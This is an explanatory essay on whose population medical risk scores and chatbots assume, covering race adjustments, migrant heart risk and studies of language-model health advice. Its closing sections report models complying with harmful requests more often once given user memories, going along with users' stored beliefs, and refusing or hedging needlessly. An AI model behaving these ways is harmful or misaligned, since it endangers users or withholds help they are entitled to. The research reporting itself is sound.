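| White man | 3.1 litres | 78%, impaired | 83%, normal |

Researchers can check an estimated glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of kidney function, against a measured one, but they cannot determine which lung volume is "normal" by taking more measurements. The old race adjustment for lung function used the average of apparently healthy Black people as the standard for Black patients. If polluted air or poverty had lowered that average, doctors using the adjustment would have counted the damage as normal.

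Reference values can also be judged by how well they predict illness. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites studies in which race-specific values did not improve the prediction of clinical events, and in which low lung function had similar implications for mortality whatever the patient's race. In April 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended the race-neutral values. These findings are a stronger reason for that change than the point that race is a social category.

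*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* applied the race-neutral equations to past tests, which moved 22.8% of Black patients to a more severe category and 19.3% of white patients to a less severe one. Diao, He and colleagues (2024) estimated the effects across the United States in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*. According to Epocrates' summary of the study, one type of impairment, without airway obstruction, would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for white veterans. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned these estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*.

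A worse lung function rating can bring treatment or compensation, but it can also disqualify someone from a job such as firefighting. A Black applicant for that job and a Black veteran seeking compensation could therefore benefit from different reference populations, even if their lung function is the same.

### The argument for keeping race

The economist Charles Manski has argued that leaving race out of risk assessments would harm patients of every race. His argument runs roughly as follows:

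1. A doctor should choose the treatment with the best expected result for the patient.
2. The expected result depends on the patient's risk, given everything the doctor knows.
3. Race sometimes changes that risk even when the doctor knows the other facts in the record.
4. A doctor who ignores race will therefore sometimes choose a worse treatment.

The third premise is a factual claim that has to be checked for each test. It holds for a kidney estimate based on creatinine alone. The evidence is much weaker for lung function, because the race-specific values did not predict illness better. The argument also does not support using a race term when a better measurement is already available, as the uniform was at the Cosmos Club.

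Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, applies similar reasoning to kidney disease. Creatinine is only an indirect measure of kidney function, so on this view two patients with the same expected GFR deserve the same treatment, even if their creatinine differs. Williams adds that a variable can improve a prediction whether it is biological or social, and would prefer separate equations for Black and non-Black patients.

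In 2025, Madison Coots, Sharad Goel and colleagues studied how much patients lose when risk scores for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer omit race. Without race, the predictions were clearly miscalibrated for some groups, but at least 95% of people would have received the same decision either way. Those whose decision changed were mostly near the action threshold, where treating and not treating are about equally good.

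Suppose a tablet removes a quarter of a person's heart risk and is worth taking above a risk of 10%. At that threshold it prevents 2.5 heart attacks per 100 people, which just makes up for its burdens. A race-free score estimates a woman's risk at 9% when it is really 11%, so she goes untreated. For 100 women like her, the tablet would have prevented 2.75 heart attacks, a net gain of only 0.25 after subtracting the 2.5 that make up for its burdens. For people at 30% the net gain would be 5 per 100, but either score would lead them to treatment.

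This is a good answer to Manski for many screening and treatment decisions. It works less well for transplants, because a patient with a GFR of 20 isn't indifferent to joining the queue. Coots and colleagues also found that race could matter more when doctors have to ration care.

The 95% also depends on counting everyone. *Assessing Race-Neutral Tests for Lung Function*, from the Institute for Public Accuracy, reports Diao and colleagues' estimate that 12.5 million of 249 million Americans, likewise about 5%, could have their lung impairment reclassified. But the share can be much larger among patients. In the military's records, 44% of people with moderate to severe kidney disease by at least one equation changed category.

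### A poor proxy and biased records

One objection to using race is that it is a crude substitute for the factors that matter. The American kidney adjustment is an example, because it does not suit all Black populations. Williams cites studies of Congolese and Ghanaian people in which the 2009 equation was more accurate without its race term. He suggests that these groups had less muscle on average than Black Americans, and therefore less creatinine. If so, a doctor in Madrid would have no good reason to apply the American adjustment to a patient from Congo.

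Defenders can reply that a crude proxy may still improve the average prediction in the country where researchers tested it. Genetic ancestry might be a more precise proxy. In a study that Williams cites, each 10% increase in African ancestry was associated with about 1% more creatinine among African Americans. But few patients have had their ancestry tested, and muscle is closer to the cause. In a small French study, the amount of muscle on a scan accounted for almost all the difference in creatinine between Black and white patients. An American study that estimated muscle less directly did not get the same result.

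Williams also asks why doctors accept sex as an input if they reject race. The 2021 kidney equation still uses sex, and for a similar reason, since men have more muscle on average. Sex is a proxy here too, and creatinine levels differ before and after gender transition. The case for including sex is probably stronger than the case for an American racial category, because the average difference in muscle is found in many countries. Leaving out a relevant trait can also make a score inaccurate, as in Hu's example of Emily, whose score was too high because it didn't account for her sex.

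A more serious objection is that medical records reflect unequal care. Suppose 10% of people in two equally large groups have a disease, but doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in one group and only 60% in the other. A score that is trained on diagnoses and uses group membership will give the groups risks of 9% and 6%. It will then direct less care to the group whose cases doctors already miss more often. Without group membership, the score will give everyone a risk of 7.5%, which is closer to the true 10% for the neglected group and further from it for the other, but too low for both.

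Leaving out race therefore only partly corrects the error, and other inputs, such as a person's address, may bring the difference back. Better data on who is really ill would help both groups. The objection also applies less to the kidney equation, because researchers fitted it to direct measurements of GFR instead of to doctors' diagnoses.

Stigma is harder to measure. A race term can lead people to think that Black bodies are different by nature and to overlook causes that could be changed, such as bad housing or poor access to doctors. Defenders of the term can reply that a patient shouldn't receive a less accurate result in order to improve how doctors think about race. That reply is reasonable if the gain in accuracy is large and well established. If the term changes few decisions, or nobody has checked whether it helps the group in question, even a modest risk of stigma could outweigh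 any gain in accuracy.

### When a group's own data make its predictions worse

*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) shows that whole groups can be worse off when they tell a model more about themselves, even if the model becomes more accurate on average. Manski's argument may suggest that people can only gain. In the paper's example, a model predicts which of 101 people are ill. Without sex and age, it must give everyone the same answer, and "healthy" is right slightly more often than "ill". With sex and age, it can add one fixed amount to the score for being female and another for being young.

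| Group | People | Ill | Errors without sex and age | Errors with sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 101 | 50 | 50 | 24 |

Total errors fall by half, but the model is now wrong about every young woman. To classify older women as ill and older men as healthy, it has to add points for being female. Young men already score high enough to count as ill, so young women, who get the extra points, must too. A model of this form must misclassify at least one of the four groups, and it makes the fewest errors when that group is the smallest.

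Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for the fair use of group data. Let *R*(*g*, *h*) be the error rate for group *g* when its members report that they belong to group *h*, and let *R*₀(*g*) be its error rate under a model that doesn't use group membership. For every group *g* and every other group *h*,

*R*(*g*, *g*) ≤ *R*₀(*g*) and *R*(*g*, *g*) ≤ *R*(*g*, *h*).

The first condition means that the group does at least as well as it would by withholding its data, and the second means that it couldn't do better by lying about its traits. Neither condition holds for young women. Using the group data raises their error rate from zero to 100%, and a young woman who claimed to be an older man would get the right answer. Designers can test the conditions by training one more model without the group data and comparing errors for each combination of traits.

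The same thing happens with real patients. In data on 1,152 people tested for sleep apnoea, adding age and sex as inputs lowered the overall error in the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but the error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. The researchers also built a model to predict deaths among critically ill patients with kidney injury. Adding both sex and race reduced its overall error by 1.4 percentage points but increased the error for Black men by 2.7 points. This test had only about 400 patients across six groups, so the exact figures are uncertain.

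These failures don't show that race or sex should never be an input. In the example with 101 people, a separate term for each of the four combinations would remove every error. Separate models can do the same, much as Williams proposes for kidneys. But small groups may not have enough data for their own models, and their estimates would then need shrinkage. A simpler remedy is to use whichever model works best for each group, even if that model uses no group data.

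The man in Spain could have the same problem if designers added a single term to SCORE2 for people born in very-high-risk countries. In the Catalan records, the coronary gap between migrants and locals is larger among women than among men, so one multiplier for both sexes would probably be too high for him and too low for a woman with his history. It might still be better for both than no adjustment, but the designers would have to check this separately for men and women.

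### Taking race out of the records

American medicine is still moving away from race adjustments. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have dropped them. The twelve Philadelphia systems have also removed race from a calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean and from guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy. The PREVENT heart equations never included race. McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) notes that adoption of the 2021 kidney equation has been uneven. In June the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations urged doctors and pharmacists nationwide to use race-free kidney estimates for medication decisions as well.

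Medicare, the American public insurance programme, covers many people with kidney failure. In July 2025 the agency that runs it stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several forms, including the one for patients starting treatment for kidney failure. Medicare had used this information to rate dialysis centres, which filter patients' blood when their kidneys no longer can. The ratings compare the number of deaths at a centre with the number expected for patients like those it treats.

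Researchers at Brown University used data from 2017 to 2020 to recalculate the ratings of 6,895 dialysis centres without race and ethnicity as inputs. The university's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big impacts* (2026) reports that 27% of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients moved into a better category, and about 15% of the centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse one.

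The direction of the shift suggests that the old formula predicted fewer deaths among Black dialysis patients than among otherwise similar patients. Suppose a centre had 20 deaths when the old formula predicted 18, or 11% more than predicted. If the formula without race predicts 21, the centre looks slightly better than average. If the lower prediction was correct, the new rating hides a problem from the patients who most need to know about it.

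The reasons for leaving race out of a formula don't justify a decision to stop recording it. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend collecting race to check how well a model works for each group, even when the model doesn't use it for predictions, and telling patients that this is the purpose. Medicare hasn't yet made clear how it will calculate future ratings. Unless it can get data on patients' race from another source, it won't be able to check whether those ratings are as accurate for centres with many Black patients as for other centres.

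## The population a chatbot assumes when it is told nothing

SCORE2's developers published the studies and countries behind their figures, so anyone can check whose outcomes produced the 5.9% for the man in Spain. A chatbot's developers usually can't provide such a list. A chatbot runs on a *language model*, a program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous collection of it. That collection mixes American hospital websites, British guidelines, research papers and forum posts, and training doesn't record which population each health claim described. Developers then tune the model towards answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer, so its answers also reflect the graders' standards for good advice.

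If a man asks a chatbot about his heart risk without saying where he lives, the answer will still suit some populations better than others. A decision aid's *default population* is the one it assumes when the user hasn't said enough to choose one. In a language model, this default is mostly a by-product of training, and it rarely appears in the answers.

Most training text is in English. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, gave seven models 1,975 health claims that British and European regulators had authorised, translated into 21 languages. The models accepted about 97% of the claims in English and about 89% in Persian, and accuracy tended to fall as a language's grammar differed more from English. The test is fairly weak, because every claim was true and a model that accepted everything would have scored 100%. It also doesn't show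 which country's population the models assume, since people all over the world write about health in English.

### The disease rates behind the answers

A more direct test is to ask models for disease rates and compare the answers with surveys. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) did this in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, using ten American datasets on health, work, education and crime. Their example is a tired 45-year-old woman who asks a chatbot how likely someone of her age, weight and smoking habits is to have diabetes.

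The scale runs from 0, for answers no better than guessing, to 100, for answers statistically indistinguishable from the survey's. On questions that mentioned two to five traits of a person, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored higher than the open models, which included versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3, Mistral and DeepSeek. But a chatbot that ignored everything about a person except nationality, and gave everyone the national average, would have scored 46, higher than any of the models.

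Tuning the models to follow instructions made little difference, and web access didn't help GPT-4.1 on the 11 tasks where it had scored zero. Newer models may well do better, but these had trouble even with the United States, which English-language text covers heavily. Plečko and colleagues did not test any other country.

Models also misrepresent who falls ill. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 descriptions of American patients with 18 conditions. For the median condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high with o3-mini and 31 points too high with DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study had found an excess of 15 points with GPT-4.

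A small sample of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning justified the model's choices on the grounds that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, but included no figures. A group with a higher rate of a disease can still be a minority of patients. If a disease is twice as common in a group that makes up 13% of the population as in everyone else, that group accounts for only about 23% of cases. The models may also have treated a request for a patient as a request for a typical patient, in which case asking for the rate itself might produce a better figure.

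The errors remain when models simulate members of the public. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared 28,800 simulated mental-health responses from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 with an American health survey. The results matched no real population. Each simulated person's stated background strongly affected the answers, but the effects differed between models.

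Naming a country doesn't reliably fix the problem. In *Does Country Matter?*, Munira and Kabir (2026) gave the records of adults in Bangladesh to two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, and asked whether each person had chronic kidney disease. They kept the 156 people both models had classified correctly, 65 of whom had the disease, and then changed only the country in the prompt.

Qwen3 still identified all 65 with Spain as the country, but only 59 with Finland and 50 with Norway or Iceland. It found fewer with Tonga (at most 55) than with Finland, although kidney disease is relatively common in Tonga and relatively rare in Finland, so a lower count might make more sense for Finland. Mistral's results varied less, except that it wrongly diagnosed 20 of the 91 healthy people when the prompt placed them in the United Arab Emirates.

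Because Munira and Kabir started from cases that both models got right, a new country could only leave accuracy unchanged or lower it. The drops therefore exaggerate the overall loss of accuracy, though this doesn't explain why the countries ranked in such an odd order. A yes-or-no diagnosis also depends on both a probability and a threshold, so the experiment can't show which of the two changed.

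### One patient in six languages

In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described a 38-year-old patient with a two-week headache that painkillers didn't relieve, worsening blurred vision, morning nausea and occasional spots before the eyes. These symptoms could come from a tension headache or from dangerous pressure inside the skull. Wong wrote the description in six languages and gave each version to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 30 times, at a setting that allows little random variation. The model had to rate severity from 1 to 10 and choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care, and Wong recorded the two answers separately. In a second round, Wong added a sentence in the same language placing the patient in the United States.

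| Language of the prompt | Average severity, no location | Emergency room, no location | Emergency room, US stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 20% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 13.3% | 70% |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 8.0 | 0% | 46.7% |

When no location was given, severity ratings were nearly equal across languages, but the rate of emergency-room advice ranged from zero to almost a third. English had the lowest average severity and tied for the highest emergency-room rate. The assumed population therefore seems to have changed the threshold for recommending emergency care, not the estimate of how ill the patient was. Small differences in that estimate could have gone unnoticed because severity was rated out of 10 rather than as a probability, but they would have to be very small to fit these ratings and still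 explain the gap in advice.

The threshold can differ between countries even when patients are equally cautious, because it also depends on what care is available. If a patient in Tokyo can see a specialist and have a scan the same day, an appointment may be as safe as the emergency room, but that isn't true somewhere with a three-week wait. An assistant that assumes the wrong country can therefore misjudge what care is available even if it judges the patient's attitude to risk correctly.

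The patient would have had no way to notice. In every language, Gemini's stated reasoning covered pressure in the skull and the need for a scan, but never location. A Hindi speaker in San Francisco would have read that a doctor's appointment was the right step.

### Whether the model infers a country from the language

Wong's explanation for the results is that the prompt's language suggests a country, and the advice follows that country's medical customs. On this account, English prompts get American advice, which sends people to the emergency room more readily than Japanese advice does, because the custom in Japan is to go to a clinic first.

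Some of the evidence fits well with the idea that the model assumes a patient is in the United States when an English prompt gives no location. When Wong kept the prompt in English but placed the patient in Mumbai, the emergency-room rate fell from 30% to 0%, the same as for Hindi prompts. Placing the patient in Tokyo lowered it to 6.7%, close to the 0% for Japanese prompts. Adding the United States to an English prompt made no clear difference, as expected.

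The Tokyo result is much less certain than the Mumbai result. Tokyo had two emergency-room answers out of 30, against nine out of 30 for plain English. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (2–21% and 17–48%), which doesn't rule out a real difference. In a direct comparison, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time, so the result is suggestive.

Wong also had Gemini translate the Japanese prompt into English and then assess it. The rate of emergency-room recommendations rose from 0% to 36.7%, so Gemini could evidently interpret the symptoms described in Japanese. This is good evidence that the language itself affected the advice, but it doesn't show that the language did so by suggesting a country.

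The American results are the main difficulty for the idea that language matters only because it suggests a country. Stating the country should then have brought the rates for the six languages closer together, but the gap between the highest and lowest grew from 30 percentage points to almost 57. Chinese prompts led to emergency room recommendations 96.7% of the time and English prompts 40% of the time, and the confidence intervals for these two rates are far apart.

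Language still mattered after Wong fixed the location. Perhaps a Chinese speaker in the United States looks like a visitor or a recent immigrant with no regular doctor, for whom the emergency room is the easiest way to get care. Or perhaps a sentence about being abroad makes any case look more urgent. Placing the Japanese-speaking patient in Japan and the Chinese-speaking patient in China would help separate these possibilities, because it would state a location without placing either patient abroad.

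The study covers one model and one set of symptoms. Neither doctors nor independent native speakers checked the prompts, and the study had no doctors' answers for comparison, so it can't show which language got the best advice. It is still fairly strong evidence that this model's advice depended on where the patient seemed to be, but weaker evidence about how the model came to assume a location.

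Wong did not test Romanian, but if the explanation is even partly right, the man in Spain might get different advice depending on which of his two languages he used, even though his health would be the same. Writing in Spanish wouldn't show where he lives either. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, point out that a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires.

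### Labels that change the care

A patient's income or identity can have a similar effect. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). They suggested scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

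*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that all nine models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments. The models recommended mental-health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups roughly six to seven times more often than for other groups.

Some labels are medically relevant. A homeless patient may find it hard to return for a second visit, which is a reason to do more at the first. It is much harder to see why a scan should be more useful for a richer patient with the same symptoms. Richer patients may have received more scans in the cases described in the training text. If so, the models learned which patients doctors had scanned rather than which patients needed scans, much as a score trained on diagnoses learns which patients doctors have diagnosed.

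Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the researchers also compared the labelled cases with doctors' judgements and with the same cases without a label. The unlabelled cases can help identify a model's default population, because the label that changes the advice least is probably closest to what the model already assumed. By that test, Gemini's default for English prompts in Wong's study was an American patient. However, a label can also leave the advice unchanged because it is irrelevant to the case.

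### Western prescriptions in Uganda

The default population can also affect which treatments a model recommends. Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, used notes on children with epilepsy from two patient groups in Uganda. For each visit, the model (mainly OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b) had to propose three drug regimens. The researchers counted a success if one of the three exactly matched the doctor's prescription.

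Neurologists who reviewed the model's reasoning found that it recommended drugs that are hard to get in Uganda and underused those on the national list. One noted that valproate is easier to get there than levetiracetam. Rajesh and colleagues conclude that the model erred by applying Western prescribing habits in Uganda, not by lacking medical knowledge.

The researchers then had the system compare its proposals with the real prescriptions of 50 local patients and write itself lessons from its mistakes, without retraining the model. The success rate rose from 44% to 90% for first visits in the first group of patients where the doctor had prescribed a single drug, so the local records evidently helped a great deal.

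The "Western habits" explanation is only partly convincing. Three models with extra medical training, given the same basic prompt, succeeded at 65–68% of those visits, so a lack of medical knowledge was probably part of the problem too. Of the seven recurring faults the reviewers identified, only two clearly concerned the place: ignoring which drugs were available, and overlooking infections that trigger seizures. The others included general mistakes, such as losing track of earlier treatment and missing dangerous drug combinations.

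The model's output wasn't always wrong when it differed from the doctor's, either. Two neurologists reviewed 60 visits, which the researchers had chosen to include many failures, and accepted the model's output in 104 of 120 judgements. Doctors had helped write the prompt for this version. The researchers caution that local prescriptions reflect price and supply as well as medical judgement. A model that copies them reflects what doctors could give, which is useful to a family that needs a drug today but would be a poor guide if supplies improved.

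### Tests that assume a country

Developers rely on tests to find such problems, but the tests have default populations too. Bui and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Dey and colleagues evaluated a chatbot that gives Indian women information about sexual and reproductive health in local languages. They graded its answers with HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores health advice against written criteria. The chatbot lost points for dietary advice that suited India but didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States, and for breastfeeding advice that left out American federal law.

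If developers use a benchmark with these errors to choose between versions of a model, or to tune one, they will favour advice written for Americans even when the user is in India. The model's assumptions could then become more American while its score improved.

Many multilingual tests have a related weakness. Their makers translate the questions from one language and keep the original answers, so any difference in answers between languages counts as an error. That is reasonable for a question about how a drug works, but not for one about when to start cancer screening, since national guidelines differ. Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that separates the two kinds of question.

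They also surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States on whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to the culture. Anthropologists favoured adapting, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. The choice is easier if language and location are treated separately. Wong's results suggest that advice should fit the health system the patient can use, which is a reason to find out where the patient is rather than guess from the language. But nobody has shown that patients do better with adapted answers. Dey and colleagues showed that the benchmark penalised locally appropriate advice, but did not follow the women to see whether the advice had helped them.

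## What changes when the assistant knows about the user

An assistant needs a default population only when it knows too little about the person asking. Many chatbots now keep notes from earlier conversations, so the man in Spain might not have to repeat that he smokes or where he grew up. The assistant could then use a closer reference class and give him better advice, provided the notes are right and the model uses them well.

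Researchers judge health advice in two ways. In *context-blind evaluation*, the judge sees only the conversation and has to imagine some default user to decide whether the answer would be safe for someone asking that question. In *context-aware evaluation*, the judge also gets facts about the user and decides whether the answer is safe for that person.

### One answer, different users

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods. They took questions about health and money from themes on Reddit, removed all personal details, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented users at three levels of vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 facts, including age, income, family and health. Highly vulnerable users had several problems at once, such as chronic illness,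 debt and isolation.

OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, with and without the profile. The ratings reflected how likely harm was, how severe it would be, and how well the answer guarded against it. The table shows the average ratings for health advice.

| Model that gave the advice | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
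| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

The answers were identical in every column, but their rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") once o3 was told that the user was highly vulnerable. Ratings of financial advice fell similarly. For users with few problems, ratings of financial advice rose by about 0.7 points, so the ratings made without user context were too pessimistic for this group.

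In one case, the question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The model recommended eating a little less, walking more, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist every two weeks. The user in the profile was a 17-year-old girl who had recently regained weight after anorexia and was still in therapy. For her, counting and weighing could trigger a relapse. The answer told people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only after all the instructions. Like the broken leg in Meehl's example, her history should override whatever is true of most people who ask this question.

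A financial case is less convincing. A single father who earned $18,000 a year and owed $3,500 on credit cards asked what to do with a small inheritance. The model suggested putting it in a savings account while he decided. Kempermann and colleagues count this as harmful because his cards charged over 20% interest and savings paid about 4%. But on $3,500 that difference is about $47 a month, and the same answer then recommended paying off expensive debts.

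The direction of the fall is much more credible than its size, which is uncertain for other reasons too. No doctors or financial advisers checked o3's ratings. Its instructions also allowed it to take off a point for a highly vulnerable user, which could account for up to half of the two-point fall.

The models hadn't seen the profiles, so Kempermann and colleagues tested whether the problem would disappear if users described themselves. They added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question. With five facts, the gap between the two ratings for highly vulnerable users narrowed but didn't close. It fell from a little over two points to about 1.4 for health advice, and from about 1.8 to 0.8 for financial advice.

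Adding the facts that professionals considered most important had about the same effect as adding those that ordinary users said they would mention. For health questions, the two lists of five had 4.5 facts in common on average. But people may reveal less in practice than they say they would, so the real gap could be wider.

### Models that are given the profile

Part of the remaining gap could come from facts that were still missing, and part from models failing to use the facts they had. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the second possibility by giving 18 models the relevant fact about the user along with each request. The researchers wrote 157 profiles, mostly of people with an illness or a criminal record, and collected 1,507 requests that would be harmless from most people but risky from someone with the matching profile. For example, a pregnant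 user might ask a shopping assistant to order beer.

On average, the models refused only 18.6% of these requests. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%. Having the fact was evidently not enough. When the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet list what it should avoid with this user before answering, it refused 83.5%. The same method raised the average for 15 general-purpose models only from 21.3% to 28.0%. All the models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

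To check whether models refuse too much, the test also included 429 requests of the same kind from healthy adults with no criminal record. Models fulfilled 81.6% of these harmless requests. Models that refused more of the risky requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. But because all the harmless requests came from healthy users, a model could get a perfect score by refusing every request from ill users and none from healthy ones.

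Refusal is also a crude standard. A pregnant woman may be buying beer for her guests, and a short warning would serve her better than a refusal, but the test classifies answers only by whether they fulfil or reject the request.

### Real conversations in four countries

Studies of invented users can show that context matters, but not how often it matters in practice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rated ChatGPT's messages on the seven-point scale from Kempermann and colleagues' study. Each conversation got the score of its worst message, and a score of 3 or less counted as high-risk.

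On this measure, 20.6% of health conversations were high-risk in Nigeria, 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan. The rate was 33–48% for questions about symptoms, illnesses and ongoing care, but 8–12% for general health information. In all four countries, more than half of the people who asked about health had at least one high-risk conversation.

Scoring a conversation by its worst message makes long conversations look more dangerous. If every message had an independent 5% chance of a high-risk rating, 23% of conversations with five messages would be rated high-risk, and 40% of those with ten. This may be one reason the high-risk rate rose with newer versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The researchers mention longer conversations as a possible cause.

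They then scored conversations again with a profile of the user. A second model extracted lasting facts about health and circumstances from everything the user had written in earlier conversations. This was possible for 5,657 conversations from 427 users. These conversations were riskier than average even without the profile. The table gives the approximate results per 1,000 conversations.

| | High-risk with profile | Not high-risk with profile | Total |
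|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk without profile | 267 | 26 | 293 |
| Not high-risk without profile | 182 | 525 | 707 |
| Total | 449 | 551 | 1,000 |

The high-risk share rose by about 16 percentage points overall, and by 13 to 17 points depending on the country. Of the 707 conversations that had seemed safe enough, 182, or about one in four, were high-risk for the person asking. These results come from the riskier group of conversations, so one can't add 16 points to the earlier figure of one in five.

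The high-risk share rose most for fitness and lifestyle advice, by 26 to 30 points. ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting exercises to an Indian user who wanted to tone muscle. Gemini scored this advice 6 without the user's profile and 1 with it, because the user had had surgery on the small intestine, which made a hernia or internal tearing a serious danger. Friendly advice to a Brazilian user on growing closer to a relative scored 7 without the profile and 1 with it, because the relative had abused the user in childhood.

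### How far to trust the ratings

Both examples are believable, but the overall rates depend on Gemini's ratings. One researcher read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each. This is some reassurance, but the researcher knew Gemini had flagged them and was not checking for dangers it had missed. No clinicians rated the conversations.

The instructions for the second pass also differed from those for the first because, as in the earlier study, they let the judge take off a point for vulnerable users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reply that the three component scores, which were defined the same way in both passes, also shifted toward higher risk. With the profile, Gemini rated harm as more likely and more severe, and the safeguards as weaker.

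This helps, but doesn't settle the matter. Before giving those scores, Gemini had to check the user's age, habits, illnesses, family and finances, mostly for added risks and constraints. Such instructions may lead a judge to find more danger in almost any answer. The researchers could test this by giving Gemini another user's profile. If the scores fell nearly as much, the instructions would be responsible for most of the change.

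Random variation in the ratings can't easily explain the result on its own, because it should move similar numbers of conversations in each direction, and 182 per 1,000 became high-risk while only 26 stopped being high-risk. The "one in four" figure probably includes some random changes, since it counts movement in only one direction.

The donors were paid crowdworkers willing to share their chat histories. In India and Pakistan they were mostly young and male, and 107 people in Brazil supplied nearly half of the conversations that Gemini scored with a profile. The percentages therefore describe these users and can't be read as rates for whole countries. Some of the conversations took place before ChatGPT could remember earlier ones, so in those cases it couldn't have used the facts in the profile. Nobody followed the users to find out whether they came to harm.

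The study could not detect advice that was too cautious for the person. Its scale measures harm and safeguards, and lists a recommendation to consult a professional as an example of negligible risk. An assistant that answered every question with "see a doctor" would score very well, even if users lost a day's pay to learn that nothing was wrong. The 26 conversations per 1,000 that stopped being high-risk aren't evidence of needless caution either, because the advice in them was just less dangerous than it had seemed. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT's advice often misses personal dangers, but it can't show whether personalised advice should be more cautious on average.

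### Harmless histories and harmful requests

All three studies suggest that assistants should use personal facts more, but other experiments show how such facts can make answers worse. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five models memories of ordinary life, such as hobbies, work and plans, and then made requests that a model should refuse. Their test, PS-Bench, combined each model with five memory systems. In all 25 combinations, the model complied with harmful requests more often on average than it did without memories.

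GPT-4o complied with 14.5% of the requests when it had no memories of the user and 24.5–29.3% when it did. Across all combinations, the relative increase ranged from 15.8% to 243.7%. The largest was for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose compliance rate rose from 9.0% to 30.9%. In a typical failure, a model with a memory of the user's hobby treated a dangerous request as an innocent question about that hobby.

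To find out which memories raised compliance, the researchers added harmless conversations on a single theme, such as loneliness or money trouble. Compliance rose mainly for harmful requests related to that theme, so a filter that removed unrelated memories would have kept the ones that raised it. A pleasant history is some evidence that a person means no harm, but it doesn't reduce the harm that dangerous instructions can do.

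In tests, reminding GPT-4o-mini not to use personal information to justify unsafe requests reduced its compliance with them by about 27% on average. The reminder had little effect on how well the model recalled the user's details with two of the three memory systems, but recall became clearly worse with the third. The histories were partly synthetic, and the test covered single requests instead of long conversations, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

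### Irrelevant facts and flattery

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked at two other problems: irrelevant memories that affect an answer, and stored beliefs that a model goes along with. The median failure rates across 18 models were 53% and about 97%, respectively. These figures overstate how often such failures happen in everyday use, because the researchers searched for difficult cases and counted a case as failed if any of three answers failed. A model could reach 53% if each answer had about a 22% chance of failing.

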